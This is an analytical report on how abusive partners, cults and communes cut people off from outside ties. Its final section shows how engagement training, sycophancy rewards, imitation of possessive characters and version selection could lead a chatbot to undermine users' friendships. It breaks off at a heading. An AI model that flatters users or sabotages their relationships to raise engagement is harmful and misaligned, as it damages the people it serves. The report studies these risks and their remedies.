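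After six months, the women's attachment to their partners had fallen by only about 27%. Dutton and Painter report that total abuse, how intermittent it was, and differences in power together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment at that point. Intermittency and shifts in power were among the strongest predictors.

This seems to conflict with Rusbult and Martz's finding that worse abuse went with weaker commitment. Both can be true if commitment and attachment are different things, since a woman can be determined never to go back to her abusive partner and still miss him badly.

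But the 55% doesn't show that intermittent abuse caused the attachment. Women who missed their partners most may have remembered more good days between the bad ones, which would make the abuse look more intermittent. The 27% is also hard to interpret without comparing it to a similar group who left non-abusive relationships, because people grieve for those relationships too. *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* concludes that no theory of these attachments is widely accepted. The encyclopedia entry *Traumatic Bonding* similarly warns that research on victims' lingering affection has not been rigorous enough for definitive findings.

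Lesiak and Gelsthorpe studied the bond only in women who were financially independent and said they had stayed purely because of their feelings. Many had lived apart from their partners, and most wanted to reunite with men who had abandoned them. Several compared the attachment to drug addiction, and three had moved to another city to avoid contact. Their accounts suggest that a strong bond can form without captivity or financial dependence. But because the women were chosen for their attachment, the researchers can't tell how many others go through the same alternation of cruelty and kindness and feel only relief when it ends.

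### How far abusers plan

Lesiak and Gelsthorpe conclude that abusers create trauma bonds deliberately. In the University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build ‘trauma bonds’ with victims* (2025), Lesiak speaks of "deliberate brainwashing" and says the women's stories were so alike that they might have been describing the same man. She compares the pattern of affection and cruelty to a slot machine's unpredictable wins and sudden losses.

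The researchers interviewed no abusers, though. A victim can report what her partner did and how it affected her, but she has to infer his intentions. One participant said that her partner had told friends about her childhood, which made her ashamed to be around them. She said, "With hindsight, I think he did it to distance me from them." She may be right, but he could also have been showing off or trying to hurt her. The similarity between the stories doesn't prove a shared strategy either. Men may pick up the same ideas about jealousy and ownership from the culture around them, or discover independently that the same behaviour works.

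Tolmie and colleagues attribute less foresight to abusers. They write that an abuser develops his tactics "by trial and error over time" on the person he knows most intimately, so the tactics differ from couple to couple even though the general pattern is the same.

Suppose a man feels uneasy whenever his girlfriend goes out. One Friday he argues with her about it, and she goes anyway. The next Friday he sulks, and she cancels. He feels better, so he sulks again the week after. She also learns that cancelling spares her a miserable evening, and within a year she has stopped making plans. Each time, he wanted her company that night, but he never had to think about her friendships as a whole or imagine her without any, and he may sincerely believe he is just sensitive.

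Trial and error could also explain why abuse so often starts after a couple marry or move in together. On this account, outbursts that would have ended the relationship in its first month no longer do so once leaving means finding somewhere to live, so the abuser meets less resistance and carries on. Some of the men in Northern Ireland suspected that their partners had hidden their behaviour until they married or moved in, which would take planning, while others blamed stress or mental illness.

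The interrogators Biderman studied show that people can get better at coercion without understanding it well. Their early attempts were mostly inept, and their success "tripled with experience". Biderman doubted that they had any special knowledge of the mind. He headed the effects in his chart "(Purposes?)" and warned that the people who used these methods probably thought of them differently. They also insisted on elaborate displays of repentance, even though almost all the airmen refused to give them and North Korean interrogators got false confessions faster by less elaborate means.

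The evidence that abusive partners learn in this way is thin. Tolmie and colleagues describe coercive control as trial and error, but they did not follow any couple to see which tactics a man dropped and which he kept. Some abuse seems to continue regardless of its results. Friesen kept the house immaculate and tried to make the children behave perfectly, and her partner hit her anyway. A woman in the Swedish study had learned to read her partner's moods, but found that sometimes nothing she did made any difference. Other acts are plainly deliberate, such as unscrewing a spark plug to keep a partner at home for the day, but a man who does this needn't have planned the years of isolation that follow.

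## How high-demand groups cut off outside ties, with and without a plan

An abusive partner who drives away a woman's friends leaves her with one person to rely on. A high-demand group can drive her friends away and replace them with its own members in the same week. Scholars have disagreed for decades about how far groups plan this, and about whether they isolate their members at all or mostly recruit people who were already isolated.

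### Milieu control and love bombing

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton wrote the classic account of planned isolation. In the 1950s he interviewed 40 people, some Western and some Chinese, who had gone through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme for changing people's beliefs. In his 1961 book on the subject, he named eight features of such programmes, beginning with milieu control, which is control over communication in a person's surroundings, including what news reaches them, whom they can talk to and what they can say. Someone who never hears a second opinion has little to compare with the official one. Biderman had also put isolation first in his study of captured airmen. Both men were describing what a state could do to people in its power, and later writers applied their ideas to groups that did not physically confine their members.

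In the 1970s and 1980s much of the argument concerned the Unification Church, founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon, whose members the press called Moonies. The church invited possible recruits to residential workshops. The British sociologist Eileen Barker, who had lived in church centres for days or weeks at a time, writes in *In God's Name* that the church had near-complete control over the workshop environment. Guests could hardly talk among themselves without a member present, and a member was likely to go with them even to the bathroom. The New York Review of Books describes how Chris Edwards, who joined in California and later wrote about it, phoned home while a member listened with her ear close to his.

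Edwards's story also illustrates love bombing by a group. He felt "high from this smiling group". In some accounts, members responded to a recruit's misbehaviour with sadness rather than anger, which made him feel guilty for upsetting his hosts. Love bombing increases dependence by substituting for friends at home, since the group immediately provides the company and approval that those friends provided more slowly. The affection may be sincere. By his fourth week Edwards took pride in teaching the camp's ethic of love to new arrivals, treating them as members had treated him, perhaps without thinking of it as a technique. He was a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group.

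Practices varied between centres. The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter talked to members around the country and estimated that deception had brought in about half the recruits of the early 1970s. But in *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, Galanti (1984) describes attending a workshop while posing as a chance visitor. Members told her straight away which church they belonged to. She had been watching for hunger and lack of sleep, but she slept until 8:30 or 9:00 and ate three meals and about two snacks a day.

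The "information" part of Hassan's BITE model covers much of what Lifton called milieu control. Hassan's 2020 dissertation was the first quantitative test of the model. A questionnaire study of former members can show whether people who report one kind of control also report the others, but it needs a valid comparison group to show whether the model distinguishes controlling groups from ordinary ones.

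The Spanish psychologist Álvaro Rodríguez-Carballeira and colleagues compared psychological abuse tactics in couples, workplaces and manipulative groups, and found isolation in all three. But colleagues who isolate someone often want that person to resign, while a partner or group usually wants the person to stay. Isolation may therefore have different causes in different settings.

### Converts with few ties to lose

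Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, describe how a small religious group on the American West Coast won its first converts. The group, whose name they disguised, was the Unification Church. The two sociologists observed it from the inside from early 1962 to mid-1963, and interviewed converts, relatives, workmates and people who had taken an interest without joining. By mid-1963 the group had 21 converts, and the sociologists had full information on 15 of them.

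"Becoming a World-Saver" (Lofland and Stark, 1965) proposes seven conditions for conversion. The person is under lasting strain, tends to look for religious answers and has become a seeker, trying one faith after another. They meet the group at a turning point, such as failing at college or moving to a new town, and form a bond with at least one member. Their ties to people outside the group are absent or neutralised. In this account, these six conditions are enough for someone to profess belief, but becoming an active member also requires intensive contact with other members, daily or even hourly.

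Most of the converts had nobody close enough to interfere. A few had recently moved and knew hardly anyone nearby. More often they had acquaintances who didn't know them well enough to notice they were converting. A student whom Lofland and Stark call Lester was well known and appreciated in local religious circles but had no personal friends there. Other converts were close only to fellow seekers, who encouraged them to keep investigating.

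Closer ties could weaken in several ways. A German immigrant was strongly attached to his mother but didn't tell her about the doctrine until months after he had accepted it, and she then disowned him. When a soldier wrote to his family about his new faith, his mother replied that he was a fanatic. The letter hurt him, but he came to see it as the kind of rejection that Jesus had suffered and as a sign that he was on the right path. The group had given him a way to interpret each objection as further evidence for his faith, which could weaken his tie to his mother without anyone telling him to stop writing to her.

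An outside tie could also lead someone to leave the group. A newly married student became attached to Lester and to the group's missionary, Miss Lee, while his wife tried to share his belief and couldn't. One night, just before a prayer meeting, he announced in tears that he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. He didn't stop believing it until months later.

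This suggests that attachments influenced what people did more than arguments did. Lofland and Stark write that conversion amounted to "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Converts had often known these friends before joining. The first American convert brought in two neighbours, then one neighbour's husband joined, and then his workmate. These people kept some of their closest ties, but those ties were now with other members, so leaving the group would have put the ties at risk. In Rusbult's model of couples, leaving a partner similarly puts mutual friendships at risk.

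Members knew the value of constant contact and made it a priority to move half-convinced people into their communal houses. The German immigrant's older sister stayed in her own flat through 11 months of "subtle and not-so-subtle pressures" before moving in. Within two months she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

Lofland and Stark's model fitted all the available data, but they had developed it from the same small set of people. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, ran a better test by applying it to recruits to another group, Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement in America. They found little support for the model as a whole and instead gave most weight to emotional bonds and intensive interaction. Breschel notes in an encyclopedia entry that Lofland later maintained he had never meant the model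 for wider use. So it is safer to treat weak outside ties as something that made joining easier in the group Lofland and Stark studied than as a condition every convert must meet.

### How many people joined and stayed

To test the popular belief that the church could brainwash almost anyone, Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979 (*Stepping out of the ivory tower*, 2011). About 90% did not join. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% of those who had attended were still members two years later. Most of those who left did so voluntarily. Many years later, she found that the great majority of the first members' children had also left, although the church had had the chance to shape them from birth.

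Galanter got similar numbers in the United States from 104 participants in a 21-day sequence of workshops. He reports in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) that 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who stayed after the first two days felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left.

Galanter then compared those who joined with those who stayed past the first weekend but dropped out later. Joiners and dropouts believed the doctrine to the same degree and felt equally close to the group, but joiners had weaker ties to people outside it. In the language of dependence, joiners had worse alternatives to the group.

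This is the most direct evidence here that outside ties protect people from a high-demand group, but the groups compared are small. About nine of the 104 people joined, and about 21 dropped out later. Galanter also gave his tests during the workshops, so some joiners may have understated their outside ties because they were already pulling away from friends and family.

Selection alone can produce a pattern like this. Suppose 1,000 people attend a workshop, 200 with weak outside ties and 800 with strong ones. If 30% of those with weak ties and 5% of those with strong ties join, the church gains 60 + 40 = 100 members. People with weak ties were a fifth of the attendees but are three-fifths of the new members. A visitor might notice that most new members had weak outside ties and conclude that the church had isolated them, although none of them lost any ties by joining.

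### The dispute over brainwashing

Barker's and Galanter's counts persuaded many sociologists that the workshops were neither irresistible nor irreversible. On this view, most recruits' circumstances already inclined them to join, and those who stayed had found something they wanted. Barker did not deny that groups influence people. She thought neither complete control nor completely free choice was likely to explain joining. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a collection of citations on how many people leave, argues that if cults kept the people they recruited, they would have grown exponentially and taken over the world long ago.

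Other critics asked who gained from talk of brainwashing. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* argues that it suited nearly everyone except the members. Rival religious leaders could use it to accuse the new groups of unfair competition, and society's leaders could blame a technique for the loss of its "brightest and best". These motives are a reason to be careful with testimony, though they don't make the claims false. The American Psychological Association also declined to endorse theories of brainwashing in new religious movements, because it judged the science behind them not rigorous enough.

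*A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims* reports that defenders of the control account explained how brainwashing could work without prison guards by arguing that psychological coercion, through affection, guilt and group pressure, was more effective than physical force. The psychologist Margaret Singer, a leading defender, describes in *The process of brainwashing* a West Virginia couple who had been good citizens and loving parents before they joined a cult. Their leader accused their 23-month-old son of hitting or pushing her grandchild and insisted that he apologise. The father beat the boy for more than two and a half hours while the mother was in the room, and the boy allegedly died as a result.

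The case shows how far members may go once a leader has authority over them, but not how the couple came to join. People in the dispute often confuse these two questions. Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who defended the idea of brainwashing, moved the discussion from recruitment to how hard it is to leave. If brainwashing is mainly a way of keeping members, the 90% who went home after a workshop are poor evidence against it, because the church had only a few days with them. The high turnover among people who did join is much better evidence against it, although it comes from only one church.

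In Barker's figures, almost 4% of the people who attended a short programme were still members two years later. Some defenders also see this as evidence of a powerful technique, because only about 1% of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's crusades answered the call to come forward, and those people then returned to their families and jobs. But people who agree to stay at a residential workshop are probably more interested than a crowd at a rally, so the comparison exaggerates the workshop's effect. The London figures may also understate what the church achieved at Boonville, its camp in California, where recruiters had more systematic methods.

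A group can recruit people who are already detached and then detach them further. Both seem to have happened in Barker's case study of a woman she calls Amy, who wanted to get away from an overbearing father and joined a spiritual movement through yoga classes. The movement treated members' families as outsiders and cut Amy off from relatives and former friends until she believed she had nowhere else to turn. If two members grew too close, leaders might also send them to different parts of the world. Amy was often lonely even though she was always among people. She found it hard to check her doubts when everyone around her seemed to agree, and she eventually took part in an attempted hijacking.

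Outsiders also contributed to the isolation. In the 1970s and 1980s, some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their beliefs. Barker found that these children often returned to the movement more fanatical and much less willing to trust their parents. Many would have left anyway. The parents' attempt to restore the relationship made their children more dependent on the movement, which had done nothing to cause this.

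Deprogramming also affects the evidence from former members. *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, another of Galanter's studies, covers 66 former members, 23 of whom reported serious emotional problems after leaving. After nearly four years on average, they seemed to have settled into stable lives, and most still felt some loyalty to the church. Those who had been deprogrammed had more negative views. A researcher who found former members mainly through deprogrammers or campaign groups would therefore hear more negative accounts than one who used membership lists.

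Neither Barker's counts nor Galanter's tests tracked people's friendships from before they met the group, so they can't show how much these groups isolate people. But they do show that many people can spend a weekend under close milieu control and then go back to their lives.

### Rules that keep communes together

Members of the Unification Church knew they were trying to recruit people. Groups can also adopt isolating practices for reasons unrelated to control, and some sociologists have argued that these practices help groups last.

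*Commitment and Social Organization* (Kanter, 1968) compares utopian communities in nineteenth-century America and identifies six processes that bound members to them. Three of these detached members from what they might have had outside the group. Members made sacrifices, gave up relationships that competed with the group (renunciation), and accepted criticism of their old selves. The other three attached members to the group. They invested their time and property, took part in shared activities that brought them closer together (communion), and surrendered to the group's authority.

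The communities that lasted generally used more of these methods than those that soon collapsed. The Kirkus review of Kanter's later book, *Commitment and Community* (1972), mentions "strict regulation of outside contacts" among them. *The Success of American Communes* describes a similar result from Hugh Gardner, who studied communes founded much more recently. He found that the more successful communes demanded more commitment, which he measured with an index that included renunciation of the outside world.

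Kanter counted a community as successful if it survived for 25 years. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) reviews the objections to her work. One is that she recorded a community as celibate even if it had practised celibacy for only part of its life. A settlement that lasted 80 years had far more time to try out strict rules than one that failed after two, so communities could have had more rules because they lasted longer. The sociologist John Hall went back to Kanter's data and found that a shared ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers were both associated with commitment. German-speaking migrants who founded a religious colony in Iowa would have had few friends among their neighbours whatever their rules were.

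Rubin and colleagues also object that longevity is a poor measure of success, and they surveyed existing communities to find a better one. In 215 usable responses, how a community made decisions mattered more to success than any other factor, including its age. But they measured success by asking how satisfied members were with how their community made decisions, so the measure nearly guaranteed this result.

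### Why a costly rule can pay

In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) explains how a group could benefit from rules that seem only to make its members' lives harder. He treats religion as a club whose members enjoy it more when others take part wholeheartedly. Such a club attracts free riders, who come for the singing and meals but leave the work to others. His model assumes that members are rational and have no special religious motives.

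In an invented example, a church has ten members, each with one free evening a week. An evening's work for the church is worth 1 unit to every member, including the person who does it. An evening out is worth 3 units to the person who takes it and nothing to anyone else. If the other nine are working, a member who also works gets 10 units, but one who goes out gets 9 + 3 = 12. So everybody goes out, no church work gets done, and each member gets 3 units.

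The church then bans alcohol and requires old-fashioned clothes. Members now feel out of place elsewhere, and an evening out is worth only 0.5. A member who goes out while the others work gets 9 + 0.5 = 9.5, which is less than the 10 from working, so everyone works.

| Rule | Member works, others work | Member goes out, others work | Everyone goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 12 | 3 |
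| Costly rule | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Each member has gone from 3 units to 10, although the rule only spoiled their evenings elsewhere. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) quotes Iannaccone's conclusion that "many members come out ahead". Someone who cares only about the suppers may decide the clothes aren't worth it and leave, which raises the remaining members' average commitment.

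Carvalho, in *Religious Clubs*, calls these two effects screening and substitution. In substitution, members shift time and money from outside activities to the group because the outside activities have become less rewarding. In the terms used for couples, this is closer to sabotage, since the rule makes the alternatives worse instead of making the group better. But the rule needn't involve hostility to outsiders. A dress code, for example, can stop casual friendships even if the group never criticizes members' friends.

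Members can be better off under the rule in the example and also more dependent on the church. The rule itself doesn't stop anyone from leaving, and a member who quits can buy ordinary clothes and have evenings worth 3 again. But Everyday Sociology Blog points out that people this committed to a church have probably built up few social resources outside it, and would lose what they had invested if they left. For someone who quits after ten years in the church, an evening out might be worth only 1, because there is nobody left to spend it with.

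Iannaccone's model shows that a strange rule can be worth having, but not where the rule came from. A minister who knows nothing about free riders might ban alcohol purely because he thinks drinking is a sin, and the ban could still keep the choir full.

### Costly requirements in 83 communes

*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested a related theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. The theory holds that following a demanding ritual or taboo signals commitment. People who don't believe in the group can still claim to be loyal, but they are unlikely to give up meat, alcohol and private property for it. Members who meet such demands can therefore trust one another and cooperate more easily.

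Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler collected records of what each commune required of its members and how long it survived. Religious communes with more demanding requirements lasted longer, but there was no such relationship among secular communes. Rubin and colleagues list uniform clothing, abstinence from alcohol and limited communication with outsiders among the demands that were associated with long survival.

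Strict rules helped religious communes last but not secular ones, such as socialist communes, which is hard to explain if the rules worked merely by making the outside world less attractive. Sosis and Alcorta suggest in *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred* that a person who expects a pleasant afterlife will find a fast less of a burden, or more rewarding, than an unbeliever will, and that performing the ritual strengthens the belief. A secular member who must give up seeing old friends may just resent the rule and leave. In that case, the rule has reduced satisfaction with the commune more than it has reduced the appeal of life outside, as too many quarrels can in a couple.

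The communes' records can't show how much isolation itself helped communes last. A commune that limited contact with outsiders probably had other strict rules too, so shared property or shared worship might better explain its long life. Sosis and Alcorta observe that distinctive religious markers and taboos often keep believers from gaining socially or economically from outsiders. Some isolation is therefore a by-product of many strict rules, including ones that don't mention outsiders.

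Results from later communes don't all fit this pattern. Researchers who followed 454 modern American communes between 1995 and 2000 found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they allowed for other factors. Survival depended on how many people lived in the commune, whether it owned its land and how long it had existed.

### Selection without a designer

Isolating practices could become common because groups that have them outlast groups without them. Sosis and Alcorta describe a similar theory from the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who argues that religions came to promote cooperation through a long process in which "some religious experiments and ideas survive, others do not."

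Bans on visiting relatives can spread among communes even if no founder knows that they help a commune last. Suppose 20 communes start in the same year. Ten forbid visits because their founders think the world is sinful, and ten allow them. After a decade, five of the strict communes and two of the others survive. The share that forbid visits has risen from 50% to 71%, though no commune has changed its rules. If the next 20 founders copy the survivors, about 14 will forbid visits and 6 will allow them. If survival rates stay the same, about seven of the eight communes left after another decade will be strict.

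A process like this needs variation, retention and differences in survival. Groups must differ in what they do, because if every commune forbade visits, there would be no difference for selection to act on. Groups must also keep their practices from year to year, or new groups must copy them, since an advantage gained in one decade would disappear in the next if each new leader rewrote the rules. And groups with the practice must survive or spread more than groups without it.

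A practice such as banning visits can become more common among surviving groups even if it doesn't help them survive. If religious communes lasted because of shared faith and also tended to forbid visits, the ban would become more common along with the faith. Testing whether the ban itself helped would require comparing groups that are alike except for the ban, which historical records seldom allow.

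Nineteenth-century communes varied a good deal, and some lasted far longer than others. There is less evidence that the practices of the longer-lasting communes were passed on. The Hutterites, a religious group who came to the United States from Moravia, still have many communities there, so their own practices have clearly lasted. But most new founders seem not to have copied the strict groups that survived. In the survey by Rubin and colleagues, 72% of communities made decisions by consensus and only 5% followed a sole leader. Rubin and colleagues also say that religion has become much less important as a defining feature. Looser communities can remain common even if they tend to fail sooner, because people keep founding new ones for their own reasons. The survey covered only communities that had registered with an international directory, which secretive groups would probably avoid.

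Selection can also work inside a group. Edwards learned to greet newcomers warmly from the people who had greeted him. If warmth brings in recruits, those recruits will greet the next arrivals the same way, while recruiters who put people off will leave fewer imitators. A group can therefore develop an effective style of love bombing even if its leader never teaches one.

Some of these practices were deliberate. Miss Lee's followers worked to move people into their houses, and most of Kanter's long-lived communities openly asked new members to give up particular things. But a founder can intend a rule without intending its effect on the group's survival, and later members can keep it simply because it already exists. Some practices may also spread because they serve the leaders. Sosis and Alcorta cite the anthropologist Lee Cronk's argument that elites can use religion to maintain control.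 If so, a practice could persist even though it harmed most members.

Selection among communes is slow because differences in survival may take decades to appear and imitators copy imprecisely. It can work much faster when a company chooses between versions of a chatbot, because the copies are exact and results arrive within days.

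## How training for engagement could produce isolating behaviour

A company that keeps whichever version of its chatbot holds users longest could end up with one that isolates them, even if nobody there wanted that. This could also happen in at least four other ways. Training could count rewards so far ahead that damaging a user's friendship increases the total. It could reward the chatbot for agreeing with users, who lose friendships as a side effect. The chatbot could imitate possessive characters from the text it learned from, or it could drift into such a character during one long conversation. Some of these routes lead the chatbot to sabotage users' relationships, while others mostly lead it to substitute for them.

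### Sabotage that pays later

In the Finnish economists' model, an abusive man undermines his partner's job because he expects to gain from it later. Reinforcement learning can favour the same trade without anyone expecting a gain, if its horizon (how far into the future it counts a reply's consequences) is long enough. Engineers usually set the horizon with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 counts as γ if it arrives tomorrow, γ² the day after, and so on. A reward of 1 every day for ever, starting today, is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9.

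Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot receives a reward of 1 a day from a user with strong outside ties, because she spends many evenings with other people, and would receive 2 a day if her ties were weak. Each day it can reply neutrally or undermine her ties, perhaps by hinting that her sister never really listens. An undermining reply irritates her and lowers that day's reward by 0.5, but it has a 0.1 chance of permanently weakening her ties.

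Weak ties would add 1 a day from tomorrow onwards, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) today. Since one undermining reply has a 0.1 chance of bringing this about, it pays only if

0.1γ/(1 − γ) > 0.5

This holds when γ is above 5/6, which roughly corresponds to a horizon of six days. If V is the value of undermining her ties every day until they weaken, then

V = 0.5 + γ × [0.1 × 2/(1 − γ) + 0.9 × V]

The first 0.5 is the reward left for that day. The bracket covers what can happen next. Either her ties weaken and the chatbot earns 2 a day, or they survive and it tries again. At γ = 0.9 the equation becomes V = 2.3 + 0.81V, so V is about 12.1.

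| Discount factor | Always neutral | Undermining until ties weaken |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 2 | 1.27 |
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 12.1 |

This is sabotage in the full sense, because the chatbot gives up reward now in order to weaken her friendships. It would stop once those ties were weak, since undermining them further would reduce its reward and gain nothing, so a transcript from the following month might be entirely pleasant.

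The result assumes that lonelier users bring in more reward. If sociable users brought in more, say because they recommended the app to their friends, the same algorithm would favour replies that strengthened friendships.

### Control incentives

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to check whether a reward gives a system a reason to interfere with something. In their diagrams, arrows run from the system's decision to whatever it affects, and from there to the reward. The system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it could change its reward by influencing that variable, leaving aside the decision's other effects. They prove that this incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

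Their example is a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change opinions. An emotional user, for instance, might click more predictably. For the chatbot the chain is

reply → outside ties → later messages → reward

In the invented model, the control incentive over ties exists even at γ = 0.5, because weaker ties would still raise tomorrow's reward, but the immediate loss of reward outweighs that gain. At γ = 0 there is no such incentive, because only today's reward counts and the ties change too late to affect it.

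The user might still lose her friends at γ = 0 if the replies that scored best today also damaged her friendships. Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects from their definition, so it separates a chatbot whose training favours undermining because it damages friendships from one whose training takes no account of friendships. Neither case requires the system to intend anything, and for that reason *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) treats incentives and intent as separate problems.

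The diagram also suggests a remedy. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing them. A chatbot company could score replies by how much a model predicts the user would want to talk if her friendships stayed as they are. The model would need data from people the chatbot had not already made lonelier, which may be hard to find once an app has been running for years. The diagram also cannot compare the strength of different incentives, so it can show that sabotaging friendships might increase the chatbot's reward, but cannot establish that it would.

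### Rewarding agreement

Chatbot training usually has a much shorter horizon. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that developers mostly train language models on people's immediate preferences between replies, and don't measure the effects on users' lives over the following weeks.

Suppose a user has quarrelled with a friend. The chatbot could take her side or ask how the friend might have seen it. She rates the first reply more highly, so training makes similar replies more likely. She decides that she has nothing to apologise for, and the friendship cools. She gave her rating before any of that happened, so the reward doesn't reflect it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) supports the first half of this story. People rated flattering advice more highly and, after receiving it, were less willing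 to repair a conflict. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person. The study measured intentions, though, and people often make up with friends after saying they won't.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training of this kind makes agreement more common. They study a standard method that raises reward while keeping the new policy close to the old one. In its ideal form, it multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight, e^(β × reward), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β sets how hard training pushes. If a share p of the original replies agree with the user, then

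change in share = p(1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing replies − average weight of others) ÷ overall average weight

So agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies have the higher average weight. If half the replies agree, each agreeing reply scores one point more than the others, and β is 1, the share of agreeing replies rises from 50% to 73%. Shapira and colleagues trace the extra point to the people who compare replies, since a scoring model trained on the choices of raters who favour agreement will also give agreeing replies higher scores. Strong optimization can also make agreement more common when agreeing replies score worse on average, because the weights grow exponentially with reward and a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones.

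Suppose we change the invented model slightly, so that a flattering reply earns 1.2 today instead of 1 but has a 0.1 chance of permanently weakening the user's ties. Training with γ = 0 counts only today's reward, so it would favour flattery. After 30 days of flattery, about 96% of users would have weak ties, although the reward never depended on anyone's ties.

Such training can't favour a reply that lowers reward now in order to raise it later. It therefore isolates users mainly through substitution, in which a companion that always takes the user's side replaces other people. It can also harm users' other relationships directly when harmful replies are pleasant to read. A user who is furious with her sister may enjoy being told that her sister is selfish, and training would reinforce that insult, like a compliment, because she enjoys it.

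Rewarding approval doesn't always make a chatbot prolong conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly on the heart emojis users attached to its messages. The most heavily trained version said "bye" about four times as often as before, sometimes mid-conversation, because users tended to give hearts to messages that closed a chat.

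### Imitating possessive characters

As Knox and colleagues pointed out, a chatbot may be possessive simply because its training text contains many jealous characters. A prompt or a user's choice of character can make it act like one, without any engagement reward.

Developers can also make such characters more likely by accident. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion app, built a chatbot on a model that had been further trained on literature. The researchers had found that training on ordinary conversations made replies bland, while training on novels made them captivating. Lovers in novels are often jealous, and a plot tends to need conflict, so captivating replies may well include possessive ones, though the researchers did not check this.

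Even the polite assistant is a character of this kind. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that developers never fully defined the assistant, so the model fills it in from patterns in its training text. Experiments in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) fit this view. The researchers found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. When they shifted activity towards the assistant end in two models that had not yet had assistant training, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. When they shifted it far the other way in finished assistants, some began to write in mystical, poetic prose.

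Imitation can produce every isolating tactic, including threats and guilt, so it can lead to sabotage. But a chatbot that is imitating uses these tactics whether or not they work. If it plays a possessive boyfriend, it will be possessive towards users who love it and users who are about to delete the app, and it may keep complaining about a user's friends long after she has stopped seeing them. In the invented model, however, undermining stops when ties weaken. Researchers could use this difference to tell the causes apart. If long-horizon training is responsible, most of the undermining should occur among users who still have close friends, whereas undermining caused by imitation should depend on the character the chatbot plays, whoever the user is.

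### Choosing the version that keeps users

Chai Research also shows how a company can select for engagement over different periods at once. It trained a scoring model on millions of past replies to predict whether the user would send another message. The chatbot then generated several possible replies to each message, four in some of the tests, and sent the one with the highest score. The company randomly assigned users to chatbots with and without this step and compared the average length of their conversations. If a scoring model beat the previous best, the company ran a final test with new users, at least 10,000 in each group, and tracked who was still using the app over 30 days.

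The length of the test can decide which version wins. Suppose a company tests a neutral version of the chatbot from the invented model against one that undermines users' ties until they weaken. Adding up the average reward per user, without discounting, gives:

| Length of test | Neutral version | Undermining version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 | 6.2 |
| 30 days | 30 | 45.6 |

The company would discard the undermining version if the test lasted a week but keep it if the test lasted a month. This could happen even if nobody had trained either version to look ahead. The undermining version might have picked up its habits from novels, and the company would still select for them in a month-long test, just as a ban on visitors could help a commune last whatever its founder's reasons.

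Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the general form of this problem. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. A recommender can do this by changing what its users like, or by driving some of them away, which changes the mix of users. Likewise, a chatbot could make its users lonelier, or put off sociable people and keep those who were already lonely.

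Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learning algorithm behaves as though the incentive were not there. Training for immediate reward usually hides the incentive to change users, because the benefits arrive too late to count. The researchers tested whether adding a layer of selection would reveal a hidden incentive. They built a game in which cooperating lowers a program's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next turn, and they trained programs on it with γ = 0, which means that only immediate reward counts. Such a program should never cooperate, and almost none did. The researchers then trained whole populations of programs, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these programs learned to cooperate, especially in large populations.

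Cooperation is harmless in this game, but like undermining a friendship, it lowers reward today (here by 0.5) and raises it later. Adding selection to a simulated news service also made users' interests change faster. Both were toy environments, and Krueger and colleagues built the news service so that recommendations would change its users. The experiments show that selection can bring back a long horizon that training was meant to exclude, but not how often this happens in real products.

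They also tried to remedy this by repeatedly moving programs between environments, so that if one program gave up reward, another would benefit. A chatbot company could copy this by giving each user a different version every day. A version that isolated people would then raise the other versions' scores as much as its own. The remedy largely worked in the simple games but failed in the news simulation.

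Choosing the chatbot version that keeps the most users can favour either sabotage or substitution. If a kind and entertaining chatbot keeps as many users as a possessive one, the company has no reason to prefer the possessive one.

### Drift within a conversation

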